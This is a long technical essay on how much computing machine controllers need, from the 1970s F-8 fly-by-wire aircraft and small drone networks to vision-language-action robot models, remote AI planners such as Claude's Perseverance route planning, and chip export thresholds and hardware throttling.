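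The famous first flight is weaker evidence than it seems, because Krier took off and landed in direct mode, in which the computer passed stick and pedal movements to the control surfaces without using any measurement of what the aircraft was doing. The first flight with feedback, in which the computer corrected for the aircraft's rotation, came on 18 August. By late 1973 the programme had made 42 flights, totalling 58 hours, without an in-flight failure of the digital system's hardware or software.

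NASA also carried an analog backup, made up of three boxes of electronics. Each box had 67 operational amplifiers, the same component that adds up the terms in an analog PID circuit. Logic, such as circuits that compared the three channels, took up more than half of each box. The backup had no feedback from the aircraft's motion. It could be this simple because the F-8C handled acceptably in an emergency without any electronic help, whereas an unstable aircraft would have been a much harder test. Deets lists this acceptable handling among the reasons for choosing the F-8C.

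NASA kept the F-8C's hydraulic power actuators without modification and added smaller actuators to move their valves. The same hydraulics moved the tail whether the commands came from the Apollo computer or from the analog boxes.

### Ten jet engines and a gyroscope

The German firm Dornier had already flown the Do 31, a transport of about 20 tonnes that could take off vertically on ten jet engines, two under the wings and eight in pods at the wingtips. Their combined rated thrust was about 295,000 newtons, 1.5 times the aircraft's weight. The aircraft rolled in a hover by running the engines on one side harder than those on the other.

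*A Flight Evaluation of a VTOL Jet Transport* (Holzhauser, Morello and colleagues) describes the stabilisation system in the aircraft that NASA pilots tested. For pitch and roll, the system compared the angle the pilot asked for with the angle a gyroscope measured, and the difference drove servo-motors that moved the controls. For yaw, it compared rates of turn instead. Every PID update begins with the same subtraction. If the system failed, control went straight back to a mechanical linkage. Pushing the stick past a certain point also switched the system off, as a protection against faults, and the pilots disliked this so much that they avoided large stick movements.

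Dornier's better-known computers were used to design aircraft. According to *The Dornier DO-960*, an online museum's account of one of them, the company began building analog computers when it started work on vertical take-off, because the digital machines of the day couldn't solve all the differential equations that described the aircraft. To solve them on an analog computer, an engineer wires up integrators and amplifiers so that the voltages obey the same equations as the aircraft's speed and angle, then watches how the voltages change.

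The DO-960 itself came too late for the Do 31. It was a hybrid, in which a digital processor set up and monitored the analog circuits. Dornier System's brochure *Dornier 960 Simulation System* identifies that processor as an Intel 8080, which went on sale in 1974, four years after the Do 31 programme ended. Even this later machine had room for only 16 analog modules, with two integrators in each.

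### Eight-bit chips in mills and printers

Many hobby milling machines run on Grbl, a free program for the ATmega328P, the AVR chip on the Arduino Uno. Grbl can send up to 30,000 steady pulses a second, according to its documentation. Each pulse turns a stepper motor through a small fixed angle, so at 250 pulses per millimetre the tool can move at 120 millimetres a second. At top speed the chip has about 530 clock cycles for each pulse. The chip also has to read commands from a PC and plan several moves ahead, so that the tool slows down before a corner.

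Most of these machines don't measure where the tool is. Grbl counts pulses. If the cutter jams, the count no longer matches the real position, and the machine keeps cutting in the wrong place. That is acceptable in a workshop with someone watching.

Many 3D printers of the 2010s used a larger AVR chip, the ATmega2560, often with a free program called Marlin. Besides driving the motors, Marlin holds the nozzle at around 200°C with a PID loop that runs a few times a second. It can also shut off the heater if the temperature stops responding, since a loose sensor might otherwise lead to a fire. Most newer printers have 32-bit microcontrollers, which can drive the motors faster and more smoothly.

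| Controller | Machine | Program memory | Working memory | One multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-14 (1969) | Gear grinder | Up to 6 KB | Seven 12-bit registers and up to 255 on-off values | None, on-off logic only |
| Apollo computer (flown in the F-8 in 1972) | Fighter aircraft | 68 KB | 3.8 KB | 46.8 microseconds |
| ATmega328P | Hobby mill | 32 KB | 2 KB | 1.25 microseconds |
| ATmega2560 | 3D printer | 256 KB | 8 KB | 1.25 microseconds |

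The AVR times are for 16-bit numbers on chips running at 16 MHz. A desktop mill therefore has a faster processor than the fighter had, but less memory.

### A generator and a few commands

On 4 March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory, working with the US Department of Homeland Security, tested whether commands alone could destroy power equipment. In the Aurora Generator Test, researchers used a program of about 30 lines to send commands to the switchgear of a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator connected to a substation. The generator shook, smoked and broke apart in about three minutes, including pauses to assess the damage. Some pieces landed 24 metres away.

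The energy came from the engine and the power grid. As with the press, the computer supplied none of it, so a more powerful computer would not have made the commands more destructive.

But before they started, the researchers had access to the equipment and knew how a generator behaves on a grid and which commands would damage it. Once they had worked that out, they needed thirty lines of code.

### The work that came first

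The figures for every other controller in this history also describe a finished design, which could take years to produce. Much of the F-8's software outside flight control came from the Apollo lunar module with little or no change. Bairnsfather still puts the remaining design, programming and checking at about 85 person-months, or seven years of one person's work, plus 95 hours on an IBM mainframe. Just before the first moon landing, Apollo had used about 400 person-months every month.

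The mainframe simulated both the aircraft and the Apollo computer, so engineers could monitor every variable. A second simulator combined real Apollo hardware with analog and digital computers. A third, the "iron bird", was a complete F-8 on the ground with all the flight-control equipment installed. Deets reports that the engineers spent most of their checking time on mode switching and the effects of failures. They spent much less on the feedback arithmetic, probably because theory and simulation generally agreed.

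Computer simulations missed some of the worst problems. The electronics could distinguish only 45 positions between a centred stick and a fully deflected one, so the control surfaces moved in jerks. Engineers flew the early simulations with a hand controller from the lunar module, which masked the effect, but it showed up as soon as they connected the real stick. Another fault, a tiny shift in the rudder pedal sensor at high speed, appeared only in flight. Engineers fixed it with a few instructions that made the computer ignore the smallest pedal signal.

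Dornier learned in much the same way. The test pilot Drury Wood told HistoryNet that he made 145 flights in a small frame with four lift engines, built to test the control system, before moving on to a larger rig. Even the PDP-14 depended on a bigger computer. At first Digital Equipment Corporation had to write the programs for its customers, and later an engineer wrote and tested each one on a PDP-8 minicomputer before storing it permanently in the controller's memory. A hobby mill usually follows a tool path already worked out on a PC.

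So the small amount of computing a controller needs doesn't show how much went into designing it. For chip controls, though, it matters which resources the design work used. The F-8 team's 95 hours of mainframe time came to some 340 billion instructions, assuming the machine ran at a million instructions a second, which is about right for its class. A chip at the 4,800 TPP threshold can do 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it could do that many operations in about a thousandth of a second. The comparison is loose, because AI arithmetic and mainframe instructions are different things. The project mainly used skilled people, test equipment and time. A limit on accelerators wouldn't have restricted any of these, although it might matter to someone who wanted an AI model to stand in for the engineers.

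The jobs were also narrow. A gear grinder does the same few operations on one part after another. NASA restricted the F-8's speed, rate of roll and pitch angle to what the Apollo hardware could handle, and the Do 31's lift engines could run for only five minutes per start. In feedback mode, the F-8's computer used the aircraft's angles and accelerations and the positions of the pilot's controls. It had no information about the runway, the weather or other aircraft, and didn't need any because the pilot could see outside.

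## When does a machine need a powerful chip on board?

A machine without a pilot has to determine where it is, what is around it and what to do next. A microcontroller can do some of this, and recent research on small drones shows roughly how much.

### Flying ten drones with 2,084 numbers

A quadrotor, the common four-propeller drone, tips over without constant correction. Changing its propellers or battery often means retuning the controllers that make these corrections. A neural network can learn to make them instead. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the output to the next layer.

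*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a network with only 2,084 parameters that can fly quadrotors it was not trained on. Its 22 inputs are the drone's position relative to its target, its orientation, its speed, its rate of turn and the last four motor commands. The first layer reduces these to 16 numbers. The second layer combines them with 16 numbers carried over from the previous decision, which are the network's only memory. The third layer produces a command for each of the four motors. Each decision takes about 1,950 multiplications.

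The memory lets one network fly many different drones. If a motor command produces more acceleration than usual, the drone must be powerful for its weight, and the 16 carried-over numbers change to reflect that. To check this, the researchers fitted a linear formula that estimates a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from those numbers. In simulation, the formula accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in that ratio between drones.

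To train the small network, a program first generated 1,000 imaginary quadrotors weighing between 20 grams and 5 kilograms. A separate "teacher" network learned to fly each one by trial and error in simulation, which took 31 minutes per teacher on one processor core. A 16-core laptop trained all 1,000 in about 34 hours. The small network then learned to imitate every teacher, in another 1.9 hours on the same laptop. The teachers had access to the simulated motor speeds and gusts of wind, which the small network had to infer from the way the drone moved.

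The researchers tested the network on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Most were commercial models costing between $49 and $500. The network recovered after someone hit a drone hard enough to tip it past 90 degrees, and it kept control with mismatched propellers. On the Crazyflie, a small research drone, it followed a fast figure of eight with an average error of 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a network trained on that drone alone. Even on the weakest boards, it used less than 10 per cent of the available computing power.

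An earlier adaptive controller, from a different team, has 114,872 parameters, 55 times as many as RAPTOR. Eschmann and his co-authors could not run it on any of their ten drones without adding a more powerful computer, even though it relies on another controller to decide how the drone should tilt. Even so, at 100 decisions a second, the rate used in RAPTOR's training, the bigger network would need only about 11 million multiplications a second. That is roughly 0.0007 TPP, against the main export threshold of 4,800.

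### How small a network can get

Other teams have used even smaller networks. *HyperPPO* (Hegde, Huang and Sukhatme, 2023) flew a Crazyflie with a single hidden layer of four neurons, where a neuron is one of the sums that a layer computes. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) studied network size more systematically, using two hidden layers of between two and 32 neurons each to balance a pole on a cart and fly a quadrotor.

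Their training method nudges all the parameters in a random direction and then in the opposite one, tests both versions in simulation, and moves the parameters towards whichever did better. A second program then tests the network in randomly chosen situations and adds any failures to the training. A network passes when these tests show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it fails in no more than 1 per cent of situations.

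Forty networks ran on a 128 MHz microcontroller that drew about a thousandth of a watt. Each used 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and took 10 to 259 microseconds per decision. At 100 decisions a second, the slowest used less than 2.6 per cent of the available time. Two neurons per layer were enough for the pole, but for the quadrotor a network that small passed only when correcting a conventional controller.

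Training the networks took much more computing than running them. It used up to 1,000 ordinary processor cores at once, and training a quadrotor network could take more than 10 hours. With all 1,000 cores in use, that is at least 10,000 core-hours, about 20 times what RAPTOR's teachers needed. Neither project shows that small controllers generally take little computing to create, but RAPTOR shows that someone with a laptop and the right knowledge could create at least one very capable controller.

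Passing the simulated tests did not guarantee success in flight. The networks that corrected a conventional controller passed most often for the quadrotor, but the one that Cao and his co-authors chose for real flights crashed at both 50 and 100 decisions a second. They blame the conventional controller, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone. The network that worked without a conventional controller completed its course.

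### Planning several steps ahead

A controller can also choose its commands by predicting their effects, a method called model-predictive control. The chip uses a model of the machine to simulate a short period ahead, searches for the best series of commands within the machine's limits, and carries out only the first. It repeats this process at every update. This is useful when a motor is close to full power or an obstacle is in the way, but the chip must solve an optimisation problem hundreds of times a second.

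TinyMPC, a program by Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *TinyMPC*, does this on a microcontroller by splitting the problem into easier parts:

1. It ignores the limits and finds the best commands for the predicted steps. This is state feedback with an added correction d, or u = −K·x − d, where K is the table of gains.
2. It moves any value that breaks a limit to the nearest allowed one. If a motor can give at most 100 per cent and the first part asked for 120, the answer becomes 100.
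3. It turns the gap between the two answers into a penalty, which pulls the next attempt towards the limits.

The program repeats these steps until the two answers nearly agree. K normally differs for each predicted step, and calculating it involves inverting matrices, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of state variables. But if the controller predicts far enough ahead, K settles to a constant, so an engineer can calculate it in advance on a PC and store it on the chip. The remaining work is multiplying matrices by lists of numbers, and it grows only with the square of the number of state variables.

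The Crazyflie in these experiments weighed 27 grams and had a 168 MHz processor with 192 kilobytes of working memory. TinyMPC computed a plan 15 steps ahead 500 times a second, and never needed more than seven rounds of calculation to do so. OSQP, a leading general-purpose solver, would not fit in the drone's memory. On a fast figure of eight, the drone crashed almost immediately with two of its standard controllers but followed the whole path with TinyMPC.

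By a rough count, a drone with 12 state variables and four motors needs about 500 multiplications per predicted step in each round. The total is at most 500 × 15 × 7 × 500, or about 26 million multiplications a second, which is 0.002 TPP with 32-bit numbers. Even with 16-bit numbers, that would take about 40 of the 16 MHz AVR chips.

Storing K in advance assumes that the same linear model holds throughout the flight. *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC* (Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) kept that assumption but added more complicated limits, such as a cone-shaped region that the drone must stay inside as it lands. On a microcontroller, its solver ran 10.6 to 142.7 times as fast as rival solvers.

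### Where the drone's position came from

The drone running TinyMPC also dodged a stick that a researcher swung at it. It received the position of the stick's tip by radio, so it didn't have to see the stick. It got its own position from a motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room.

Many of the other experiments had similar help. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) ran a network on a standard 460 MHz flight controller, where each decision took 93 microseconds. Their drone also carried a far more powerful computer, an Nvidia Orin NX, but it only relayed position data from the motion-capture system. Several of RAPTOR's drones also got their speed measurements from motion capture, and delays in that signal probably caused some of them to bob up and down.

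A microcontroller can do some of this work. In *NMPCM*, Nguyen, Walunj and colleagues (2025) used a 600 MHz chip to estimate a drone's motion from its onboard sensors while solving a harder, nonlinear version of the predictive-control problem. The sensors included one that tracks the ground moving past and a laser that measures height. But the commands came by radio, so the chip didn't have to work out where the drone should go.

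All these drones used 32-bit microcontrollers running at 100 MHz or more. RAPTOR's arithmetic might fit on an 8-bit chip. At 24 cycles per multiplication and 100 decisions a second, it would use about 29 per cent of a 16 MHz AVR's processing time. This estimate excludes the computing needed to produce the 22 inputs. Alavilli and colleagues list insect-sized robots with 8-bit chips, but these only replay movements planned in advance.

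Images are much harder for such a chip to handle. A small black-and-white picture, 224 pixels square, takes 50,176 bytes at one byte per pixel, about 25 times the working memory of the AVR on an Arduino Uno. In colour it contains 150,528 numbers, compared with RAPTOR's 22. A program can shrink the picture or process it a few rows at a time, which may be enough to follow a painted line, but recognising an object from any angle and in any light takes far more computing.

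### Machines that find their own way

Many kinds of computers fall between a microcontroller and an AI accelerator. Some 32-bit microcontrollers can run a small neural network that detects whether a person is in view. Hegde and colleagues describe a drone that flies fast around obstacles using a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. The drone processed the images 25 times a second on a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia computer that draws up to 15 watts and scores only about 20 TPP.

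One version of the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, has three Jetson Nanos, according to Alavilli and colleagues. Each Nano has 128 graphics cores running at 921 MHz. If every core completes one 32-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, a Nano performs 0.118 trillion of them per second. Its TPP is then 2 × 0.118 × 32, or about 7.5, and the three together have about 23. A machine can therefore walk or fly around obstacles with less than 1 per cent of the computing power at the main export threshold.

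The computing a machine needs to move among people depends on what it is supposed to do when someone approaches. If it only has to stop, it can use a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, with a relay that cuts the power when anything breaks a beam. The equipment doesn't need to distinguish a hand from a cardboard box. A robot that keeps working around people has to predict where they will go, and one that helps them also has to work out what they want.

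### Robot models that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models come closest to this. They take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce movements. One of the best known is π0, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. It combines a vision network with 400 million parameters, a language model with 2 billion, and a network with 300 million that generates the movements (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, 2026). The language model is Google's Gemma, which anyone can download.

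For a robot with two arms and three cameras, the vision network turns each image into 256 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The instruction adds about 32, for a total of about 800. The movement network then refines random numbers in 10 steps into a series of 50 actions. Each action gives target positions or speeds for the robot's joints, and simpler controllers turn these into motor currents.

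As a rule of thumb, a language model needs one multiply-accumulate per parameter for each token. Processing 800 tokens with 2 billion parameters therefore takes about 1.6 trillion multiply-accumulates, about 800 million times as many as one RAPTOR decision. Jiang and colleagues treat 10 decisions a second as acceptable for a robot. At that rate, the language model alone needs about 16 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or about 500 TPP with 16-bit numbers (2 × 16 × 16).

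Most recent open models are of similar size. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 of them, all released in 2025 or 2026. SmolVLA has 0.45 billion parameters, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 has 3.14 billion, π0.5, the successor to π0, has 4.14 billion, and the largest of the 18 has 7.99 billion. Anyone can download these models, so restricting the chips needed to train new ones would not make them unavailable.

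The tests used two computers small enough to fit in a robot: Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, which draws between 40 and 130 watts, and an AMD PC processor with a similar power draw. On the Thor, one call to a model took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, and model size explained little of the difference. VLA-0, for example, was 53 times slower than GR00T N1.7 despite having only about a fifth more parameters. It outputs its movements as 208 tokens and has to run its language model again for each one.

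Before any optimisation, 10 of the 19 set-ups on the Thor produced at least 20 actions a second, the rate at which the test task used them. On the AMD processor, whose graphics unit scores about 950 TPP, nine did. Better software made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on the Thor. *rMuscle* (2026) reports 13.4 decisions a second for the same model on the same computer with another set of optimisations.

A model that produces many actions in one call can keep up with a task and still react slowly. Fifty actions at 20 a second last 2.5 seconds, and a person can walk about 3.5 metres in that time. A robot that carries out all fifty before checking its surroundings again could easily hit someone. If it checked and made a new decision 10 times a second, the person would move only about 14 centimetres between checks. One way to reach that rate is to split the work between a large model that runs occasionally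 and a small one that runs often.

These measurements are about speed. The models had versions trained for the benchmark's simulated household tasks, so the results don't show that 3 or 4 billion parameters are enough for an unfamiliar kitchen full of people. That may take a bigger model, although the computing needed for a given task is falling. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that makes 32 decisions a second on a gaming graphics card, using less than 1 gigabyte of the card's memory. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) reports nearly 20 steering decisions a second from a vision-and-language model on a Jetson AGX Orin, the Thor's predecessor, in a system designed for drones.

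### Just below the export threshold

In August 2025, Nvidia listed the humanoid robot makers Figure and Agility Robotics among the Thor's early adopters, along with Boston Dynamics and Amazon Robotics. Physical Intelligence was evaluating it. The developer kit cost $3,499, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025).

Nvidia advertises the Thor's T5000 module at 2,070 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That figure relies on sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when a model has zeros in a suitable pattern. The TPP formula uses the dense rate, which assumes no skipping. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, a post on Nvidia's developer site, gives it as 1,035 trillion. At two operations each, that is 517.5 trillion multiply-accumulates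 a second:

TPP = 2 × 517.5 × 4 = 4,140

The 8-bit figure gives almost the same score, 517 × 8 = 4,136, so the Thor falls 14 per cent short of the 4,800 threshold. Using the sparse figure would have wrongly put it well over, at 8,280. The lower threshold of 1,600 doesn't appear to apply either, because it is for dense data-centre chips and Nvidia sells the Thor for robots. A smaller module, the T4000, scores 2,400 on preliminary figures.

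The margin is narrow, since a successor only 16 per cent faster would reach the current threshold. Some larger systems already exceed it. According to Nvidia's datasheet, an industrial version of the Thor can be fitted with an additional graphics card. The card accounts for about 3,500 trillion of the system's 5,581 trillion sparse operations a second. Halving that to get the dense rate and multiplying by 4 bits gives the card a score of about 7,000.

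TPP is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs a robot model, because the chip often takes longer to fetch parameters from memory than to multiply them. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that its model would need at least 340 milliseconds per decision on a Thor, but only 108 on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. The Thor is slightly faster at 16-bit arithmetic, but the desktop card moves data from memory 6.6 times as fast. It also draws up to 575 watts, compared with 130 for the Thor. A chip designer could therefore make robots react faster by giving the chip faster memory, without raising its TPP.

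The next table sorts tasks by the computing they need inside the machine, assuming the machine can't send the work to a computer elsewhere. "In use" is the estimated computing the task uses, and "full chip" is the most the computer in the example could do.

| Task | What the machine must work out itself | Example of computer on board | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a press cycle or hold an oven's temperature | What to do about a few sensor readings | Relays, an analog circuit or an 8-bit microcontroller | 0 to 0.0000001 in use |
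| Stop when anyone comes near | Whether something has broken a light beam | Light curtain and relay | Close to 0 in use |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Speeds that it can't measure directly | 8-bit microcontroller | 0.000001 in use |
| Fly an unfamiliar drone, given its position and speed | How the drone responds to its motors | 32-bit microcontroller | 0.00001 in use |
| Fly a fast path within motor limits, given its position | The best commands for the next few steps | 168 MHz 32-bit microcontroller | 0.002 in use |
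| Fly around obstacles with a depth camera | What is in the way | Jetson TX2 | 20, full chip |
| Steer a drone from camera images and text | What the scene contains and which way to go | Jetson AGX Orin | 1,100, full chip |
| Handle varied objects on instruction | What the objects are, what the person wants and how to move | Jetson AGX Thor | 500 in use; 4,140, full chip |

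## Can a large AI system far away direct a simple controller?

A robot with no room for a large AI model can use one in a data centre as its planner, so only the controller has to be on board. How well this works depends on how long the machine can run between messages. Some machines need new commands every second or so, while others can follow one plan for a whole day. A machine that already stores the right program may never need the planner again.

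### Live commands over a link

On Earth, distance adds little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes about 30 milliseconds to reach a data centre 3,000 kilometres away and return. Network equipment and the model's calculations usually add more delay than that.

A robot can keep moving while it waits for new commands if it has some stored. Eight commands at 20 a second last 0.4 seconds, so a robot that requests the next batch as it starts the current one can tolerate a delay of 0.4 seconds without pausing. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes robot models with up to 552 billion parameters that send commands in batches. In some of the tests, the model computes replacement commands while the controller is still working through the previous batch. At one byte per parameter, the largest model would take up 552 gigabytes, more than four times the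 memory of Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor robot computer, so it would have to run outside the robot.

A stock of commands prevents pauses, but the commands may be out of date by the time the robot uses them. *VLA Handover* (2026) measured both effects in simulated tasks. When a model on a server issued all the commands, lengthening the average delay from 0.1 to 1 second added 3.6 to 5 seconds to the average task and lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points. If the robot ran out of commands, it held still until the server replied. A small model on the robot can reduce the waiting if it issues most of the commands itself and calls the server only when it is likely to fail.

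An arm bolted to a table can safely hold still while it waits for commands, but a drone has to keep adjusting its motors to stay level. Balancing takes very little information, according to the data-rate theorem, but errors grow quickly during any delay, so the control loop that keeps the drone level must run on board.

For slower movements, better software can make up for a lot of delay. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box. A model with 7 billion parameters ran on one computer, and a second computer handled the camera images and movements. With an extra second of round-trip delay, the arm succeeded in eight trials out of ten, or seven when the researchers moved the target during the reach. A rival method that had done equally well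 without the extra delay failed every time. The test had only ten trials per setting, and the second computer had a gaming graphics card, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller. *FutureRTC* (2026) compensates for delay by predicting what the situation will be when the commands take effect. Its two-armed robot, directed by a model on another machine, stacked plates and folded towels even with an extra 150 milliseconds of delay.

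Planners that reason in words can take much longer. In *HiMe* (2026), a typical planning call took 39 seconds when the model ran on a remote commercial service and 6 to 7 seconds when it ran locally. The delay was tolerable because the robot called the planner only when it needed a new plan, while a faster control loop handled the movements. A robot can carry out many control steps between decisions. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a general-purpose AI agent tried to water a plant with a simulated robot. It timed out on the first attempt and missed the plant on the second. With feedback, it succeeded on the third, which took 164 calls to the simulator and 12,536 control steps, or about 76 steps per call.

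The link can also disappear. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) is about mobile robots that have a signal only in some places, so they need to choose where to be when they next call the model.

### Perseverance's two drives

On Mars, the signal delay rules out live driving from Earth. In December 2025, a signal took about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and NASA's Perseverance rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. At its top speed of 152 metres an hour, the rover would cover about 100 metres in the 40 minutes needed to send a picture to Earth and receive a reply. Human drivers have therefore planned rover routes in advance, as a series of waypoints, for 28 years.

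On 8 and 10 December, Perseverance followed routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. NASA (2026) gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. The process had five steps:

1. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover, along with pictures from orbit and measurements of the terrain's slope.
2. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format designed for Mars rovers.
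3. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.
4. They reviewed the plan and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.
5. They sent the commands to Mars. Between waypoints, the rover's own AutoNav system could steer around obstacles.

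People supplied the background knowledge and edited the draft route, so NASA's description of the route as made without the input of human route planners seems fair only for the first draft. The engineers estimated that using Claude this way would halve the time it takes to plan a route.

The computer that carried out the plan has a RAD 750 processor running at up to 200 MHz, 256 megabytes of working memory and 2 gigabytes of flash storage, according to NASA's *Rover Components*. If the processor can do one 32-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 0.0002 × 32, or about 0.013. Reaching the main export threshold of 4,800 would take 375,000 of these processors. This calculation leaves out a separate board that speeds up the rover's image processing. The plan is also small. The longer drive contains about 25 ten-metre segments, and 25 pairs of 32-bit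 coordinates take up 200 bytes, although the real command file would be larger.

The rover completed the drive in two and a half hours, whereas the signals alone would have taken nearly 17 hours if the drivers had approved each of those segments separately.

A processor of a kind that many smartphones used in the mid-2010s has done more than a large AI model to extend the time that the Perseverance rover can act alone. Until recently, the rover's estimate of its position could be off by up to 35 metres on long drives, so it sometimes stopped early in case it was too close to a hazard. Getting a correction from Earth could take a day or more. In February, NASA (2026) announced that the rover could now find its position to within about 25 centimetres by comparing its pictures with a stored map. This takes about two minutes on the processor, which runs more than 100 times faster than the rover's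 main computers. NASA says that this allows drives of potentially unlimited length without contact with Earth.

Perseverance is an easy case in some ways because it moves slowly and can stop safely. Many factory machines share those advantages. A mill that follows a stored tool path can receive it a week in advance, and the path stays valid until someone changes the part, the tool or the position of the metal.

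### A policy stored in the machine

A planner can also supply a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policy is a table that gives the right output for every combination of sensor readings. With two sensors and 100 levels for each, the table has 10,000 entries. At one byte each, they fit in the 32 kilobytes of program memory on an Arduino Uno's chip. A third such sensor raises the total to a million entries, far more than the chip can hold.

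A neural network can often represent a policy more compactly. The drone controller RAPTOR has 2,084 parameters, which take up about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. Once a policy is installed, the machine can act without the planner, unaffected by delays on the link, as long as conditions stay within the range the policy was designed for. However, the policy covers only part of the job. RAPTOR can hold a drone at a target position, but something else has to choose the position.

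### What language models have done with robots

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic tested how much a language model helps people who aren't roboticists program a robot. In August 2025 it divided eight of its researchers into two teams, gave each team a four-legged robot, and let only one team use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. The teams differed most in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude read incorrect claims online, gave up on the easiest method too early, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

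The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident. It told its robot to walk at 1 metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. The robot's controllers had worked as intended, and the mistake was in the plan.

By June 2026 the work needed little human help. In a sequel also titled *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the team with Claude.

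It still could not make the robot fetch a beach ball, which was the goal of the exercise. Fetching the ball requires noticing when it goes off course, working out how the last push caused that, and adjusting the next one. The human teams had also failed to program this, but a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. None of the tasks required writing the software that moves the robot's legs. Similarly, *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes drone command software that an AI wrote to work with existing flight firmware.

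In a harder test, a small drone had to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs, which works with Anthropic, split the job into five parts and asked 15 models to write software for each. It compared the results with software that its own staff had written with AI coding agents. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat this baseline on four parts in at least one of ten runs, but its average result did so on only three. Its weak point was building a map from video. In a real flight, it steered the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone flew slowly and in a single office. The 15 models did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 family, so the results may already understate what models can do.

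### The case for limiting the planner

These results give supporters of accelerator controls a good response to the objection that simple controllers need very little computing. A press controller is harmless without instructions, and causing serious harm takes knowledge of the equipment and a workable plan. The researchers in the Aurora Generator Test had both before they started. If large models can supply such knowledge to people who lack it, then limiting the chips that run those models limits the danger, even if controllers remain easy to buy.

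Project Fetch supports part of this argument, since the team without Claude struggled even to connect to its robot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the most capable models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, which should make limits on computing more restrictive for anyone who needs the best model. AI systems are also getting better at breaking into computer networks, as the UK AI Security Institute documents in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and this matters for networked controllers that are already installed.

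The argument is easiest to quantify for a fleet of robots that need live commands. The language model in π0 needs about 500 TPP per robot, so the November export rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP would be enough for at most 24,000 robots. In practice the number would probably be below 12,000, because software rarely uses an accelerator's full capacity. Running a million robots would take the equivalent of at least 32,000 Nvidia H200s, and a government could plausibly notice and block an order of that size.

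### Slowing a chip down

Export controls prevent a buyer from getting a chip, and an off-switch stops everything running on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes graded limits that would slow AI work while the chip is running. Under such a limit, a user would have to wait longer for the same model or switch to a weaker one.

The method restricts memory instead of arithmetic. An accelerator has a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processing units, where it keeps numbers that it will need again. The proposed circuits could make part of the cache unavailable, delay its responses or limit how much data it delivers. A fourth control restricts access to a separate memory inside each group of processing units.

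Ma and Forzani tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100 and found that the right control depends on what the model is doing. A language model first processes the prompt, handling many tokens together and reusing the same data. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance in this phase by 80 per cent, but made almost no difference in the next phase, when the model generates its answer one token at a time. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 80 per cent in the second phase and hardly at all in the first. A throttle would therefore need at least two controls to slow the whole job. The added circuits would be tiny and could take full effect in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

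An 80 per cent cut makes a job take five times as long. How much that matters depends on the deadline:

| Job | Time at full speed | Time at one-fifth speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a robot's next movement near a person | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds | The person walks 70 cm between decisions instead of 14 cm |
| Making a new plan with *HiMe*'s larger local model | 7 seconds | 34 seconds | The robot waits longer between stages of a task |
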